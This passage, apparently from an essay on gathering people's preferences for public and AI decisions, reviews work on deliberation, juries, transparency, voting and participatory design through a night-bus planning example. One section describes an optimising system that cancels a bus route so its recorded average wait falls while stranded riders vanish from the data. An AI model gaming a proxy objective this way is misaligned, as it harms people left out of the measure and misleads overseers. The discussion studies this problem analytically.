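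One of Meirowitz's remedies is to make sure at least three people know each relevant fact, so that two others can contradict a liar. Smith might have hesitated if several neighbours had gone bowling with the same friend. A city could recruit several residents from each district and shift pattern, who could check one another's accounts of how long the buses take but not how much a bus at three in the morning is worth to the nurse.

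Mathis (2011), in *Deliberation with Evidence*, assumes that members can prove what they say and finds that both of Austen-Smith and Feddersen's conclusions reverse. Unanimity becomes the only rule that always produces full sharing of information, and uncertainty about preferences generally prevents full sharing. The veto explains much of the difference. Under unanimity, each juror can block a conviction, so she risks nothing by reporting evidence of guilt. If no proof is required, she can make that evidence up. If proof is required, she can only show real evidence or hide it, and the veto makes it safe to show. Every juror with evidence of guilt therefore shows it, and the others can infer what a silent juror has seen.

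Under majority rule, a cautious juror may hide a clue to guilt for fear that two strict colleagues will convict on it. If the others know she is cautious, they can infer from her silence that she is hiding something, but otherwise they can't tell what it means. This inference works only if every juror has a clue, since a silent juror might otherwise have nothing to show. The advice for the city depends on whether a claim can be documented. The city can ask the man with the endangered job for a letter from his employer, and should then try to learn what he stands to gain. Residents can't document how a system's answers make them feel, so Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model fits those claims better.

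The voting rule may matter less than these results suggest. In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) allow any form of conversation, public or private, in any number of rounds. They prove that all voting rules short of unanimity then have the same set of equilibrium outcomes. Jurors can agree on a verdict while they talk and then all vote for it, and no juror has a reason to vote differently because a single vote can't change the result. This holds whether the rule requires seven of twelve votes or ten. Under unanimity, one juror can block the agreed verdict, so fewer outcomes are possible. Gerardi and Yariv describe all the possible equilibrium outcomes, including bad ones, but don't predict which will occur.

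Experiments suggest that people are more honest than a purely strategic person would be. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) gave groups common or conflicting interests and had them decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. When participants could not talk, the three rules led to clearly different outcomes, much as theory predicts. When they could talk, the differences shrank and the groups made more efficient decisions under every rule. But people can also be less honest than theory predicts. In an earlier experiment by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, which Gerardi and Yariv cite, participants revealed much of their private information, but the model predicted they would reveal all of it. Laboratory stakes are small, so these results are weak evidence of how a resident who might lose his bus would behave.

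Even honest discussion can make a group less accurate. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) concludes that discussion usually improves majority decisions. For example, if ten residents have read the same leaflet, a vote without discussion counts the leaflet ten times, and discussion can reveal that they share a source. The paper also identifies four systematic exceptions in which discussion makes the majority less reliable. *Getting it right* (Woon, 2025) reports an experiment in which small groups judged whether political statements were true. Communication improved accuracy when individuals were likely to be wrong and reduced it when they were likely to be right.

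### When the audience changes what people say

A different voting rule might make the strict juror honest, but it would not reassure the woman who supports the hostel stop. The economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification and worked out its consequences in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He argues that people speaking in public weigh their effect on the decision, how others will treat them for what they say, and the satisfaction of speaking their minds. In a large group, one voice barely affects the decision, so whether people speak honestly depends mostly on whether that satisfaction outweighs their fear of how others will react.

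Kuran showed that small changes in this contest can have large effects. Suppose all ten households on a street privately want the stop but differ in how many others must speak up before they will. One household needs nobody else, two need two others each, and the remaining seven need three, four and so on up to nine. The first household speaks, nobody joins it, and the planners record one supporter. If one of the households that needed two others had needed only one, it would have joined the first, and the rest would have followed one by one until all ten had spoken in favour. The planners would have reached the opposite conclusion, even though the households' private preferences were the same in both cases. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everybody, including people who took part in them.

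Kuran also argued that preference falsification eventually affects what people privately believe. If nobody makes the case for the hostel stop, nobody examines that case, and newcomers to the street may come to sincerely oppose the stop. By then, even a perfectly confidential survey would show little support for it.

A respectable reason can make people more willing to state a view they would otherwise keep private. In *Justifying Dissent*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) gave American liberals the chance to post a tweet opposing the movement to defund the police. Participants were more willing to post it when the wording implied that they had first read credible scientific evidence for their position. Other people also judged the author of such a tweet to be less prejudiced and punished the author less. Bursztyn and colleagues call this "social cover". The briefing papers that organisers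 hand out before a discussion may also give participants a respectable reason to say something they already thought. If so, an organiser who counts every change in stated opinion after the briefing as persuasion will overestimate how many minds changed.

Elster thought the pressure of an audience could do some good. A speaker in public, like the resident in Cohen's procedure who can't simply ask for a bus past his own door, has to find a principle that supports what he wants. He may then have to accept that principle when it goes against him, and he may even come to believe in it. Elster called this the civilising force of hypocrisy. It might well improve the decision, but it also hides preferences, because the planners hear better arguments and learn less about what the speakers want.

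Elster's comparison of two constitutional assemblies is less favorable to publicity. The American delegates of 1787 met in secret in Philadelphia, while the French assembly of 1789 debated before noisy public galleries. The French speakers appealed more to principle but also played to the crowd. The Americans bargained more openly over interests and could change their minds without embarrassment. James Madison, one of the delegates, later said that the convention would never have adopted a constitution if its debates had been public.

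In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), the political theorist Simone Chambers separated two things publicity is supposed to do. It should make people examine their reasons, because others will challenge them, and look for reasons that everyone can share. Chambers argued that a mass audience discourages this examination, because speakers flatter it and avoid admitting doubt. People reason more carefully in private, but they may settle for arguments that appeal only to the interests of those present. Elster's hypocrite needs an audience, so on Chambers's view a group deliberating in private should at least be varied.

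The best evidence on real committees comes from an accident at the US Federal Reserve. Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes. The members believed the staff erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, they learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended this to all future meetings. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had warned that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

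Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared the meetings before and after the change and found that members became more reluctant to voice disagreement. They had reported in a 2004 version that this applied both to current interest rates and to the likely direction of future policy. Members disagreed aloud far more often than they voted against the chairman, so formal votes alone would have concealed much of this disagreement.

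Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to measure what each member talked about, focusing on 19 members who served both before and after the change. After the change, members used about 53% more numbers in the part of the meeting about the economy. In the policy debate, they spoke at greater length but made fewer separate statements and asked fewer questions. Some of that drop may be due to the Fed lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interruptions.

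To separate the effect of publicity from other changes in those years, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members, who had more reputation to build, with experienced ones. The newer members brought more data and covered more topics when describing the economy, which suggests they prepared harder. When debating policy, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. They also gained influence over what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, later discussed. Hansen and colleagues infer that the benefit from better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

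Publicity might work less well for citizens drawn by lot than for committee members, who spend weeks preparing and care what other economists will think of them in five years' time. A resident on a transport panel has no such career to protect, so publicity may not make her study harder, but she might still hide her views for fear of what her neighbours would think. Recording a meeting can also lead people to hold the real discussion outside it. Hansen and colleagues quote a former Fed governor who recalled that Greenspan visited the other governors one by one before each meeting to explain how he was leaning.

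Organisers can use different levels of publicity at different stages. They could hold the discussion in small closed groups, publish the arguments without names, and finish with a secret ballot. In *Why Deliberation and Voting Belong Together*, Chambers and Mark Warren suggest that the prospect of a vote may make people more inclined to reveal what they prefer during the discussion, because they know their words will count, and that a vote protects dissenters from social pressure to agree. But if the woman who supports the hostel reveals her view only in a secret ballot or a confidential survey, her neighbours don't get a chance to hear her reasons.

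### What people want after they have talked

The resident who had never thought about how far he would walk to a bus has no preference to hide, but he may form one during the meeting. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to measure such changes. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) describes how the organisers interview between 130 and 350 randomly chosen members of the public about a policy issue, send the participants balanced briefing papers, bring them together for a weekend of discussion, and then ask them the same questions again. In some polls, they also interview a control group that did not take part.

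The changes can be large. Electricity companies in Texas commissioned a series of these polls between 1996 and 1998, and Fishkin reports that the share of participants who said they would pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. They didn't have to act on their answers, and some may have said what they thought others would approve of. Still, List's review finds that participants generally become better informed as well as changing their opinions. They don't normally become unanimous, it finds, so somebody still has to combine their preferences.

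Condorcet, who proved the theorem about large groups, also discovered that combining preferences can fail in a peculiar way. Suppose three residents rank three possible timetables for the night bus:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thrifty taxpayer | Every 60 minutes | Every 30 minutes | Every 10 minutes |
| The nurse | Every 30 minutes | Every 10 minutes | Every 60 minutes |
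| The perfectionist | Every 10 minutes | Every 60 minutes | Every 30 minutes |

The taxpayer and the perfectionist prefer a bus every 60 minutes to one every 30. The taxpayer and the nurse prefer every 30 to every 10. The nurse and the perfectionist prefer every 10 to every 60. Each timetable therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and the majority preference forms a cycle. If the city puts two timetables to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever decides the order of the votes decides the timetable.

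The cycle depends on the perfectionist, who thinks a half-hourly bus is a waste of money and would rather have either a proper service or a cheap one. If the timetables are arranged from least to most frequent, the taxpayer and the nurse each like a timetable less the further it is from their favourite, so their preferences are single-peaked. The perfectionist has a peak at each end. If he decides during the discussion that a bus every 30 minutes is closer to what he wants than one every 60, all three residents have single-peaked preferences along the same line. The half-hourly bus is the favourite of the nurse, who is the median voter because one resident wants more buses than she does and one wants fewer. It then beats each of the other timetables by two votes to one, although the residents still disagree about which is best.

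List calls this a meta-consensus, meaning that people agree about what they are disagreeing over. The hypothesis is that discussion leads people to see an issue as a trade-off along one dimension, such as the environment against the economy, agree on where each option lies along it, and pick their own favourite point. In a 2013 study, List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this with nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues, from energy in Texas to the future of the monarchy in Australia. For each issue they measured the proportion of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along a common line. This proportion tended to rise after discussion, and it rose more on issues that people had thought about less, such as energy, and among participants who were better informed afterwards.

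Most people have probably thought even less about the rules for an AI system than about energy policy, so the effect might be strong for AI rules. But List acknowledges that participants might simply copy opinion leaders whose preferences happen to be single-peaked. The briefing papers may also influence which line the group agrees on. If they present the night buses as a trade-off between cost and frequency, the agreed line may leave out the noise that most concerns a resident. Single-peaked groups can also be polarised, with half of the members at each end.

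The benefit may also be small, because cycles appear to be fairly rare, at least when voters face only a few options. If three people each choose at random among the six possible rankings of three options, a cycle occurs in only 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6% of the time. The risk grows with the number of voters and options if every ranking remains equally likely. But List points out that in a large electorate even slight departures from equal likelihood can make the probability of a cycle fall towards zero, and that researchers rarely find cycles in practice.

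A theorem List proved in 2011 connects these changes of preference with the earlier worry about lying. List treats a discussion as a process that turns everyone's initial rankings into new ones, and sets five conditions on it. One is that if everybody agrees at the start, they should still agree at the end. Another is that what people conclude about any two options should depend only on what everyone initially thought about those two. With three or more options, the only process that meets all five conditions is one in which nobody changes their mind. The condition about pairs is the natural one to give up, since people do learn from what others think of a third option. But that condition protected the discussion from manipulation. Without it, a resident may be able to move his neighbours towards the timetable he wants by misreporting his view of another.

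### Voters who give weight to other people

Discussion may also make people care more about what happens to others. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, calculate how this could affect the result of a vote. Suppose 51 residents each gain 1 unit of benefit from plan A and nothing from plan B, while another 49 each gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. If everyone votes selfishly, A wins 51 to 49 and produces a total benefit of 51, whereas B would have produced 490.

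The ratio of the best available total to the total the voting rule delivers is about 9.6 here. If each of the 49 had stood to gain 1,000 from B, the ratio would have been about 961. It has no upper limit, because ballots record which plan people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Distortion is the largest value this ratio can take, so with selfish voters the distortion of majority voting is infinite. The same is true of every other rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance.

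Flanigan and colleagues then suppose that voters give some weight to the average benefit across the whole community. A voter i values option a at:

v(a) = (1 − γ) · u(a) + γ · W(a) / n

Here u(a) is the voter's own benefit, W(a) is the total benefit to all n voters, and γ is the voter's public spirit, from 0 for a purely selfish person to 1 for someone who considers only the average. In the example, the average benefit is 0.51 from A and 4.9 from B. A supporter of A therefore values A at (1 − γ) + 0.51γ and B at 4.9γ. She switches to B when 5.39γ is greater than 1, or when γ is above about 0.19. At that threshold, she still gives her own benefit about four times as much weight as the average. B wins if at least two of A's 51 supporters switch.

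The same reasoning limits how badly a vote can go. If every voter's public spirit is at least γ, then in a majority vote between two options the better one can have at most 2(1 − γ)/γ + 1 times the total benefit of the winner, which is 19 times when γ is 0.1 and 3 times when γ is 0.5. With more options, the limit depends heavily on the voting rule. Under plurality voting, where each person names one favourite, the worst case grows with the number of options and reaches 21 times with 20 options and a γ of 0.5. Under Copeland's rule, which elects the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, it is 9 times at the same γ, however many options there are. Copeland's rule still has a limit of this kind even if a large minority of the voters are entirely selfish.

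These are worst cases. More public spirit does not improve every election, and Flanigan and colleagues prove that no reasonable voting rule could guarantee that it would. They rely on other people's experiments for the claim that deliberation makes people more public-spirited. Some of those experiments found that deliberation increased empathy for people in other social groups. This is encouraging, but a voter can feel more empathy without giving others enough weight to change her vote.

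Flanigan and colleagues defend holding a vote instead of having the system choose the option with the highest total benefit. They argue that voters in a democracy are entitled to decide how strongly to weigh the good of society, and that a designer who imposed complete public spirit on them might seem undemocratic. To calculate the total benefit, the designer would also have to find out how much each person stood to gain.

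The voters have the same problem. A's supporters can give weight to the benefits of plan B only if they know about them, and they learn about them from people who want B to win. Suppose B's supporters would really gain half a unit each but convince the meeting that they would gain 10. A's supporters then switch as soon as their public spirit exceeds 0.19, and the community ends up with a total of 24.5 instead of 51. The more weight A's supporters give to the average, the less B's supporters need to exaggerate. At a weight of one half, claiming a gain of about 3.1 each is enough. Flanigan and colleagues show that their guarantees weaken only gradually when voters misjudge other people's benefits, but the guarantees offer little protection when a plan's supporters can exaggerate its benefits twentyfold and nobody can check.

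## Can stakeholders' answers replace an objective written by the designer?

If the planners go back to minimising the average wait because they can measure it and people easily exaggerate in meetings, the system may lower that average by cutting a service. Suppose ninety passengers on the busy night routes wait ten minutes each and ten on an outlying route wait forty, so the average is thirteen minutes. The system cancels the outlying route and moves its buses to the busy ones, where the wait falls to eight minutes. The other ten people now walk home. Because they no longer board a bus, their waits drop out of the records, and the recorded average also falls to eight minutes.

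The average wait was a measurable proxy for what the planners cared about. It worked well enough while people drew up the timetables, because no planner would have abandoned a district to improve the average. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out a version for AI in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, but the written objective includes only some of them. Under fairly general conditions, a system that keeps raising its score drives the omitted things as low as they will go, and the person can end up worse off than before the system started.

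People who never use a system can be harmed by what its objective leaves out. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Los Gatos, California, where routing software recommended a short cut that worked for a few cars but not for many, and the drivers who followed it clogged suburban roads. The bus planners could add a penalty for leaving a district without a service. That would fix the failure they noticed, but the next one might involve noise or how long bus drivers can safely work.

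### Treating the objective as unknown

Some researchers want the system to assume that nobody has told it the whole objective. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) quotes three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first about what these are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan formalised this idea in 2016 as what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a system act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The system assigns a probability to each possible reward and revises these probabilities as it watches the person. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the system and the system a reason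 to ask questions.

For example, a change to the timetable might have a 70% chance of making residents 10 units better off and a 30% chance of leaving them 15 units worse off. If the system makes the change without asking, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. If it first asks someone who approves the change when it is good and rejects it otherwise, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If that person gives the wrong answer with probability e, the expected benefit is 7 − 11.5e, so asking is better if e is below about 39%. But if the system is already certain the change is good, asking doesn't increase the expected benefit it calculates, even if its certainty is misplaced.

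In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a related method, inverse reward design, which treats a written objective as evidence about what the designer meant. It assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is how well the resulting behaviour would meet the true objective in the situations the designer considered, and β is how reliably the designer picks a suitable formula. If every timetable the planners tested kept a bus in each district, the instruction "minimise the average wait" would have worked equally well whether or not they minded leaving a district without a bus. The system therefore can't rule out that they did mind. A cautious system would keep the outlying route or ask.

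In both methods, a designer first chooses a set of possible objectives. If none of them includes noise, the system will never learn that a resident wants to sleep, however long it watches him. The basic assistance game also has only one person, while a city has thousands who want different things. Dobbe and colleagues add that learning from behaviour works badly when people seldom act in ways that reveal what they want, or when watching them closely would amount to surveillance.

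### Why the same choices fit different goals

A system that learns from choices has to work out both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. Suppose a nurse takes a taxi home instead of waiting twenty minutes for the bus. She may value the time more than the fare. She may prefer to save the money but wrongly think the bus has stopped running, or she may be afraid to wait at the bus stop. Her choice fits all three explanations, but the first calls for a more frequent bus, the second for a better sign and the third for a street lamp.

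Even in the simple model behind RLHF, people's choices don't show how strongly they prefer one option to another. The model predicts a choice from the difference in value between the two options multiplied by β, the person's reliability. If someone picks the bus over the taxi 73% of the time, the difference might be 1 and her reliability 1, or the difference might be 10 and her reliability 0.1. Both descriptions predict her choices equally well, but how a system should divide buses between her and somebody else depends on which one is right.

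Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider two ways to account for human biases when inferring preferences from choices. Developers could build a list of known biases into the model, but they may miss important ones. Or the system could learn people's biases along with their preferences, but then someone has to limit which errors it considers, or it can explain away any choice as a mistake. Asking people helps, because a nurse who says she would take the bus if she felt safe at the stop has ruled out several explanations for why she doesn't. But the system must still assume that she understood the question and answered sincerely.

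### A food charity run on its stakeholders' models

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues let people with a stake in a service build its decision rule. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. When a shop or canteen reports surplus food, a dispatcher picks an organisation such as a food pantry to receive it, and a volunteer delivers it. Dispatchers each handled more than a hundred donations on busy days and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The staff wanted a fairer distribution but were unsure how much extra driving it justified.

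The researchers recruited three staff members, representatives of eight recipient organisations and six donor organisations, and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one). They had drawn up eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the time since an organisation's last donation. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one in each pair should get the food. The researchers then fitted a model to each participant's choices that scores recipients by a weighted sum of the factors. This is much like the way RLHF fits scores to comparisons, except that each participant had their own model.

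Most participants later also wrote an explicit rule by assigning points to each factor. The fifteen who completed every stage then chose between the two models without knowing which was which, and ten picked the one fitted to their comparisons of cases. For the fourteen people with full results, the fitted models predicted 83% of new choices on average, and the written rules 78%. One participant kept his written rule although it predicted 76% of his choices and the fitted model 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. A staff member stressed poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared cases. She chose the model fitted to her comparisons because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. If a designer had used only one method, the objective recorded for her would have depended on which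 one it was.

For each donation, every model ranks the eligible organisations. The system combines the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives an organisation one point from each model for each organisation ranked below it. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, on average giving 46% of the voting power to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since there were only three staff members, each had about five times the weight of a recipient's representative. The dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, with the reasons for their scores, and makes the final choice.

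Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,760 past donations:

| | Dispatchers' actual choices | *WeBuildAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the less favoured half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

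The system spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had and sent more of it to poorer areas without longer drives. The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from participation. The dispatchers were overworked and chose partly from memory, so any formula that considered every organisation might have improved on their choices. Picking recipients at random spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. A fairer test would have compared the participants' models with a formula the staff wrote using the same eight factors.

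Participation corrected a mistake that such a formula would probably have contained. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave the recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One staff member suggested that she had been hearing mainly from people who complained. All the participants said that including several groups made the process seem fairer. However, one donor thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. A volunteer who saw how little weight the staff gave to poverty trusted the organisation less, although she still called the algorithm fair.

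### Asking people what the objective should be

Participants in the food study judged which organisation should be helped. In the usual economic model of dividing resources, by contrast, people report only how much each item is worth to them, and the designer decides to maximise the total. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (2024), ask what happens if people can also say how much they mind inequality. They use a standard formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

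v = u − α · (average amount by which others are ahead) − β · (average amount by which others are behind)

Here u is what a person gains from her own share, α is how much she dislikes having less than others, and β, which no longer means reliability, is how much she dislikes having more. Both averages include all the other participants, and those who are level with her count as zero. The standard approach chooses the division with the highest total u, and the participatory approach chooses the one with the highest total v.

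Suppose two districts are competing for one extra bus. The first would gain 10 from having it all night and the second would gain 8, and both have an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.05. The standard approach gives the bus to the first district, for a total gain of 10. Under the participatory approach, that division scores only 8.5, because the first district's discomfort at being 10 ahead subtracts 0.5 and the second's resentment at being 10 behind subtracts 1. If the first district has the bus for about 44% of the night and the second has it for the rest, each gains about 4.44 and neither is ahead, so the score is about 8.9. The participatory approach therefore chooses this division, which lowers the total gain by about 1.1 but raises the participatory score by about 0.4.

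With these numbers, the districts share the bus only if the gap between their gains is less than 15% of the sum. If the second district would gain only 7, the first keeps the bus. If the second would gain 9.9, sharing lowers the total by 0.05 under the old measure and raises it by about 1.45 under the new one. A mild dislike of inequality therefore changes the outcome only when that reduces the old total by a fairly small amount. Shirali and colleagues prove that the fraction of the old total at risk grows at most in proportion to the strength of this dislike, and doesn't grow with the number of people. They cite earlier work showing that strict fairness rules, such as requiring that nobody envy anyone else's share, can instead reduce the total by a larger and larger fraction as the group grows.

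One person can still lose heavily. If ten people value everything almost equally but one of them values it slightly more, the standard approach gives her nearly everything. The participatory approach may leave her only a tenth, although the total value hardly changes. Shirali and colleagues point out that the original division may be at fault in such a case.

Shirali and colleagues prove theorems and didn't survey anyone. They assume that people can state their α and β exactly and, for the main results, that people report their gains truthfully. The gain from participation is never negative, because the participatory division is defined as the best one by the participatory measure, so the gain counts in its favour only if someone already accepts that measure. A designer who adds up v counts envy as well as concern for others, and people who want to count concern for others might not want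 to count envy. In the bus example, two thirds of the pressure to share came from the second district's dislike of being behind, and the first district's dislike of being ahead would not have been enough to move the bus.

### What the designer still decides

In both cases, the participants' answers replaced only part of what a designer would otherwise have written. Lee and colleagues decided whom to ask and left out the people who eat the food, explaining that the charity had no contact details for them and that most had no experience of how donations were matched. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Volunteers came forward in response to an email, and all but one of the participants were white.

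The designer also decides which features people can weigh. The eight factors in *WeBuildAI* were ones that people often mentioned and for which Lee and colleagues had reliable data, so unmeasured needs had no weight in anyone's model. The researchers deliberately left out each organisation's type and address to avoid biased answers. This is defensible, but someone who thought shelters should come first had no way to say so. Shirali and colleagues let people adjust how much inequality matters, but the designer chooses the possible objectives and how to add up the answers. Lee and colleagues also chose the Borda rule and decided to give voting power to groups. Whether any rule for combining answers can be neutral is a major question in social choice theory.

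Someone must also decide when to stop asking questions. Thirteen participants in the food study answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their models, and two asked for extra time to adjust their rules. More questions improve the models of participants who stay, but eight of the original 23 had dropped out of the later stages because their schedules or jobs changed.

### When people like none of the choices

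San Francisco's school assignment system shows what can happen when a form doesn't ask about something people care about. From 2011, families ranked as many schools as they liked, and an algorithm matched children to places to satisfy those rankings as well as it could. The district hoped this would make classrooms more diverse and access to good schools more equal, but segregation had increased by the time its board voted to redesign the system in 2018. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, trace the failure to the idea that a ranking of existing schools captures what a family needs.

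A parent without a car might rank a nearby school first because no school bus goes to the one she would prefer. If the algorithm assigns her child to the nearby school, that counts as a success. A council representing African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, so that children wouldn't have to leave to get them, but no ranking of the existing schools could express this. Robertson and Salehi add that the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. A better matching algorithm of the same kind would therefore not have solved the problem, which lay in what the district asked and what it did with the answers.

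Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (2023), developed the objection through 27 interviews with parents and school and community staff in San Francisco and Oakland. They call the form in which people must state their wishes a preference language. Such a language can leave out some needs and take time and effort to use. One single mother took a week-long class just to learn how to apply and what to look for in a school. Parents without time for school tours relied on friends and Facebook groups, where they could pick up other people's prejudices. The sample wasn't representative, but people well beyond these two cities plausibly face similar burdens.

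People may also share goals that a preference language can't express. Even by ranking all 72 of San Francisco's elementary schools, a parent can indicate only where one child should go. A parent who wants mixed classrooms also cares where other children go, but if each school had room, just ten children could be assigned to the 72 schools in more than three billion billion ways, too many to list on a form. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the district instead work out collective goals with the community and adjust the algorithm to respect them. They also recommend shorter menus of schools, help with applications, and improvements to the schools themselves.

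These remedies conflict. A shorter menu is easier to use but lets people express less, while extra questions about the whole community make the form longer and give people with time a further advantage. Robertson and Salehi accept that rankings can work well where people have fairly equal power and resources, citing the food study as an example. A city planning night buses is probably closer to the school case, because residents who can afford taxis will have less at stake and more time to fill in forms.

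### Choices that no measurement settles

Even with better questions, the city might not get an answer. Suppose a panel can't decide between a timetable that gets shift workers home sooner and one that lets residents of a noisy street sleep. If the two were equally good, making the workers' journeys a minute shorter should make the first one better. If the panel still can't decide, the timetables were not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning they are comparable in importance, but neither is better and they are not equal. She calls a choice between them a hard choice.

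Dobbe and colleagues apply this idea to AI, where the people weighing the options also have different interests and different amounts of power. They distinguish normative uncertainty, which a system could reduce by learning more, from normative indeterminacy, where there is no agreed standard to learn. Someone who thinks every comparison has a hidden answer will deny that normative indeterminacy exists. On that view, the panel just can't tell which timetable is better, and more evidence would help. The philosophical dispute is hard to resolve, but it matters in practice because a designer who fits a number to the panel's divided answers can present the result as a measurement when she has made the choice herself.

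Dobbe and colleagues want developers to look for these choices throughout a system's life and to give the people it affects ways to object. They stress dissent, which means challenging the terms of a consultation instead of answering within them. The parents' council in San Francisco dissented in this sense when it asked for better local schools. Their framework is conceptual, and they don't report a trial of it. It also depends on someone with the power and willingness to act on an objection.

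People can challenge an objective only if they know what it is. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues therefore proposed Reward Reports, in which developers record what a system optimises, why they chose that objective, what they expect to happen and what evidence would show that they were wrong. Developers update the report as the system is used and retrained. Gilbert and colleagues contrast this with model cards, a common kind of documentation that describes a model at one point in time. They wrote sample reports for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot made by Meta, and for systems that recommend films and control traffic.

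In a Reward Report for the night buses, the city might state that it minimises the average wait of people who board and that it expects every district to keep its service. It could list a sharp fall in passengers from any district as a warning sign. A resident of the outlying district could then point to a failed prediction, which is stronger than a general complaint. But the reports Gilbert and colleagues propose are a form of documentation, and they give the resident no power to make the city change the objective.

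### Norms for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against making preferences the thing to satisfy, because preferences change, depend on context and may conflict even within one person. The sum of people's preferences, they add, need not match what is good for them or what they could accept. They propose instead that developers align each system with norms suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those norms. A bus planner and a personal assistant would have different norms, so nobody would need to work out a single objective for all of humanity. One practical advantage is that two residents who disagree about nearly everything in politics may still agree that a bus planner shouldn't skip a stop because of how the people there vote.

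A defender of preferences can reply that the residents need to know what they want before they can negotiate. Their agreement will depend on how much each stands to lose, and those who can easily do without one will have more bargaining power. Norms may also be too vague to run a system. "Serve every district fairly" doesn't specify how to divide one bus between two districts, and any number used to divide it looks much like a weight on people's preferences. The defender might add that preferences can include moral views, as they partly do in Shirali and colleagues' model.

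These replies show that role norms require information about preferences, but not that adding up preferences is enough. The choice of question also matters a great deal. The San Francisco form asked parents what they wanted for their own child, while the food study asked participants which organisation a fair service should help. The food study's question is already close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. The two approaches still differ on what to do when people's answers conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would look for terms that everyone can accept, whereas Lee and colleagues held a vote.

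### Which decisions could the public make?

So far, people have mostly answered questions about how a system should behave after someone has decided to build it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, go through the development of an AI system stage by stage and match the decisions at each stage with methods from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences:

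| Stage | What people could decide | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to build | Which tests the system must pass before use, and with what score | A vote for a small set of tests; the median of the proposed scores |
| Training data | How much of each type of data to use, and which types to exclude | Dividing up the total according to people's ratings or approvals |
| Labels | What to do when annotators disagree | A vote for one label, or a record of the spread of opinion |
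| Model design | How to trade accuracy against energy use or ease of explanation | A vote among designs that can do the job, or a veto on unacceptable ones |
| Values | Which principles go into a constitution | A vote that selects a set of principles |
| Behaviour in use | Which sources the system consults and how it handles conflicts between principles | General rules agreed in advance |

The median suits numerical limits because an extreme answer barely moves it. If five residents propose maximum waits of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 120 minutes, the median is 20 and the mean is 38. If the last resident had proposed 600 instead, the median would still be 20 but the mean would be 134. People would often want to trade the choice of tests against the required scores, but Bachmann and colleagues know of no method for choosing the two together.

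The first row matters most for the objections from San Francisco. Residents can reject a system if they decide the conditions for using it at all, but not if they only rank its outputs. The later rows are harder to open to public input, because few people have views about training settings and developers can always say that the task requires a particular design. Bachmann and colleagues suggest letting people judge consequences such as energy use, or letting organisations with technical expertise represent them. They also expect that people will often need to deliberate before they can answer meaningfully.

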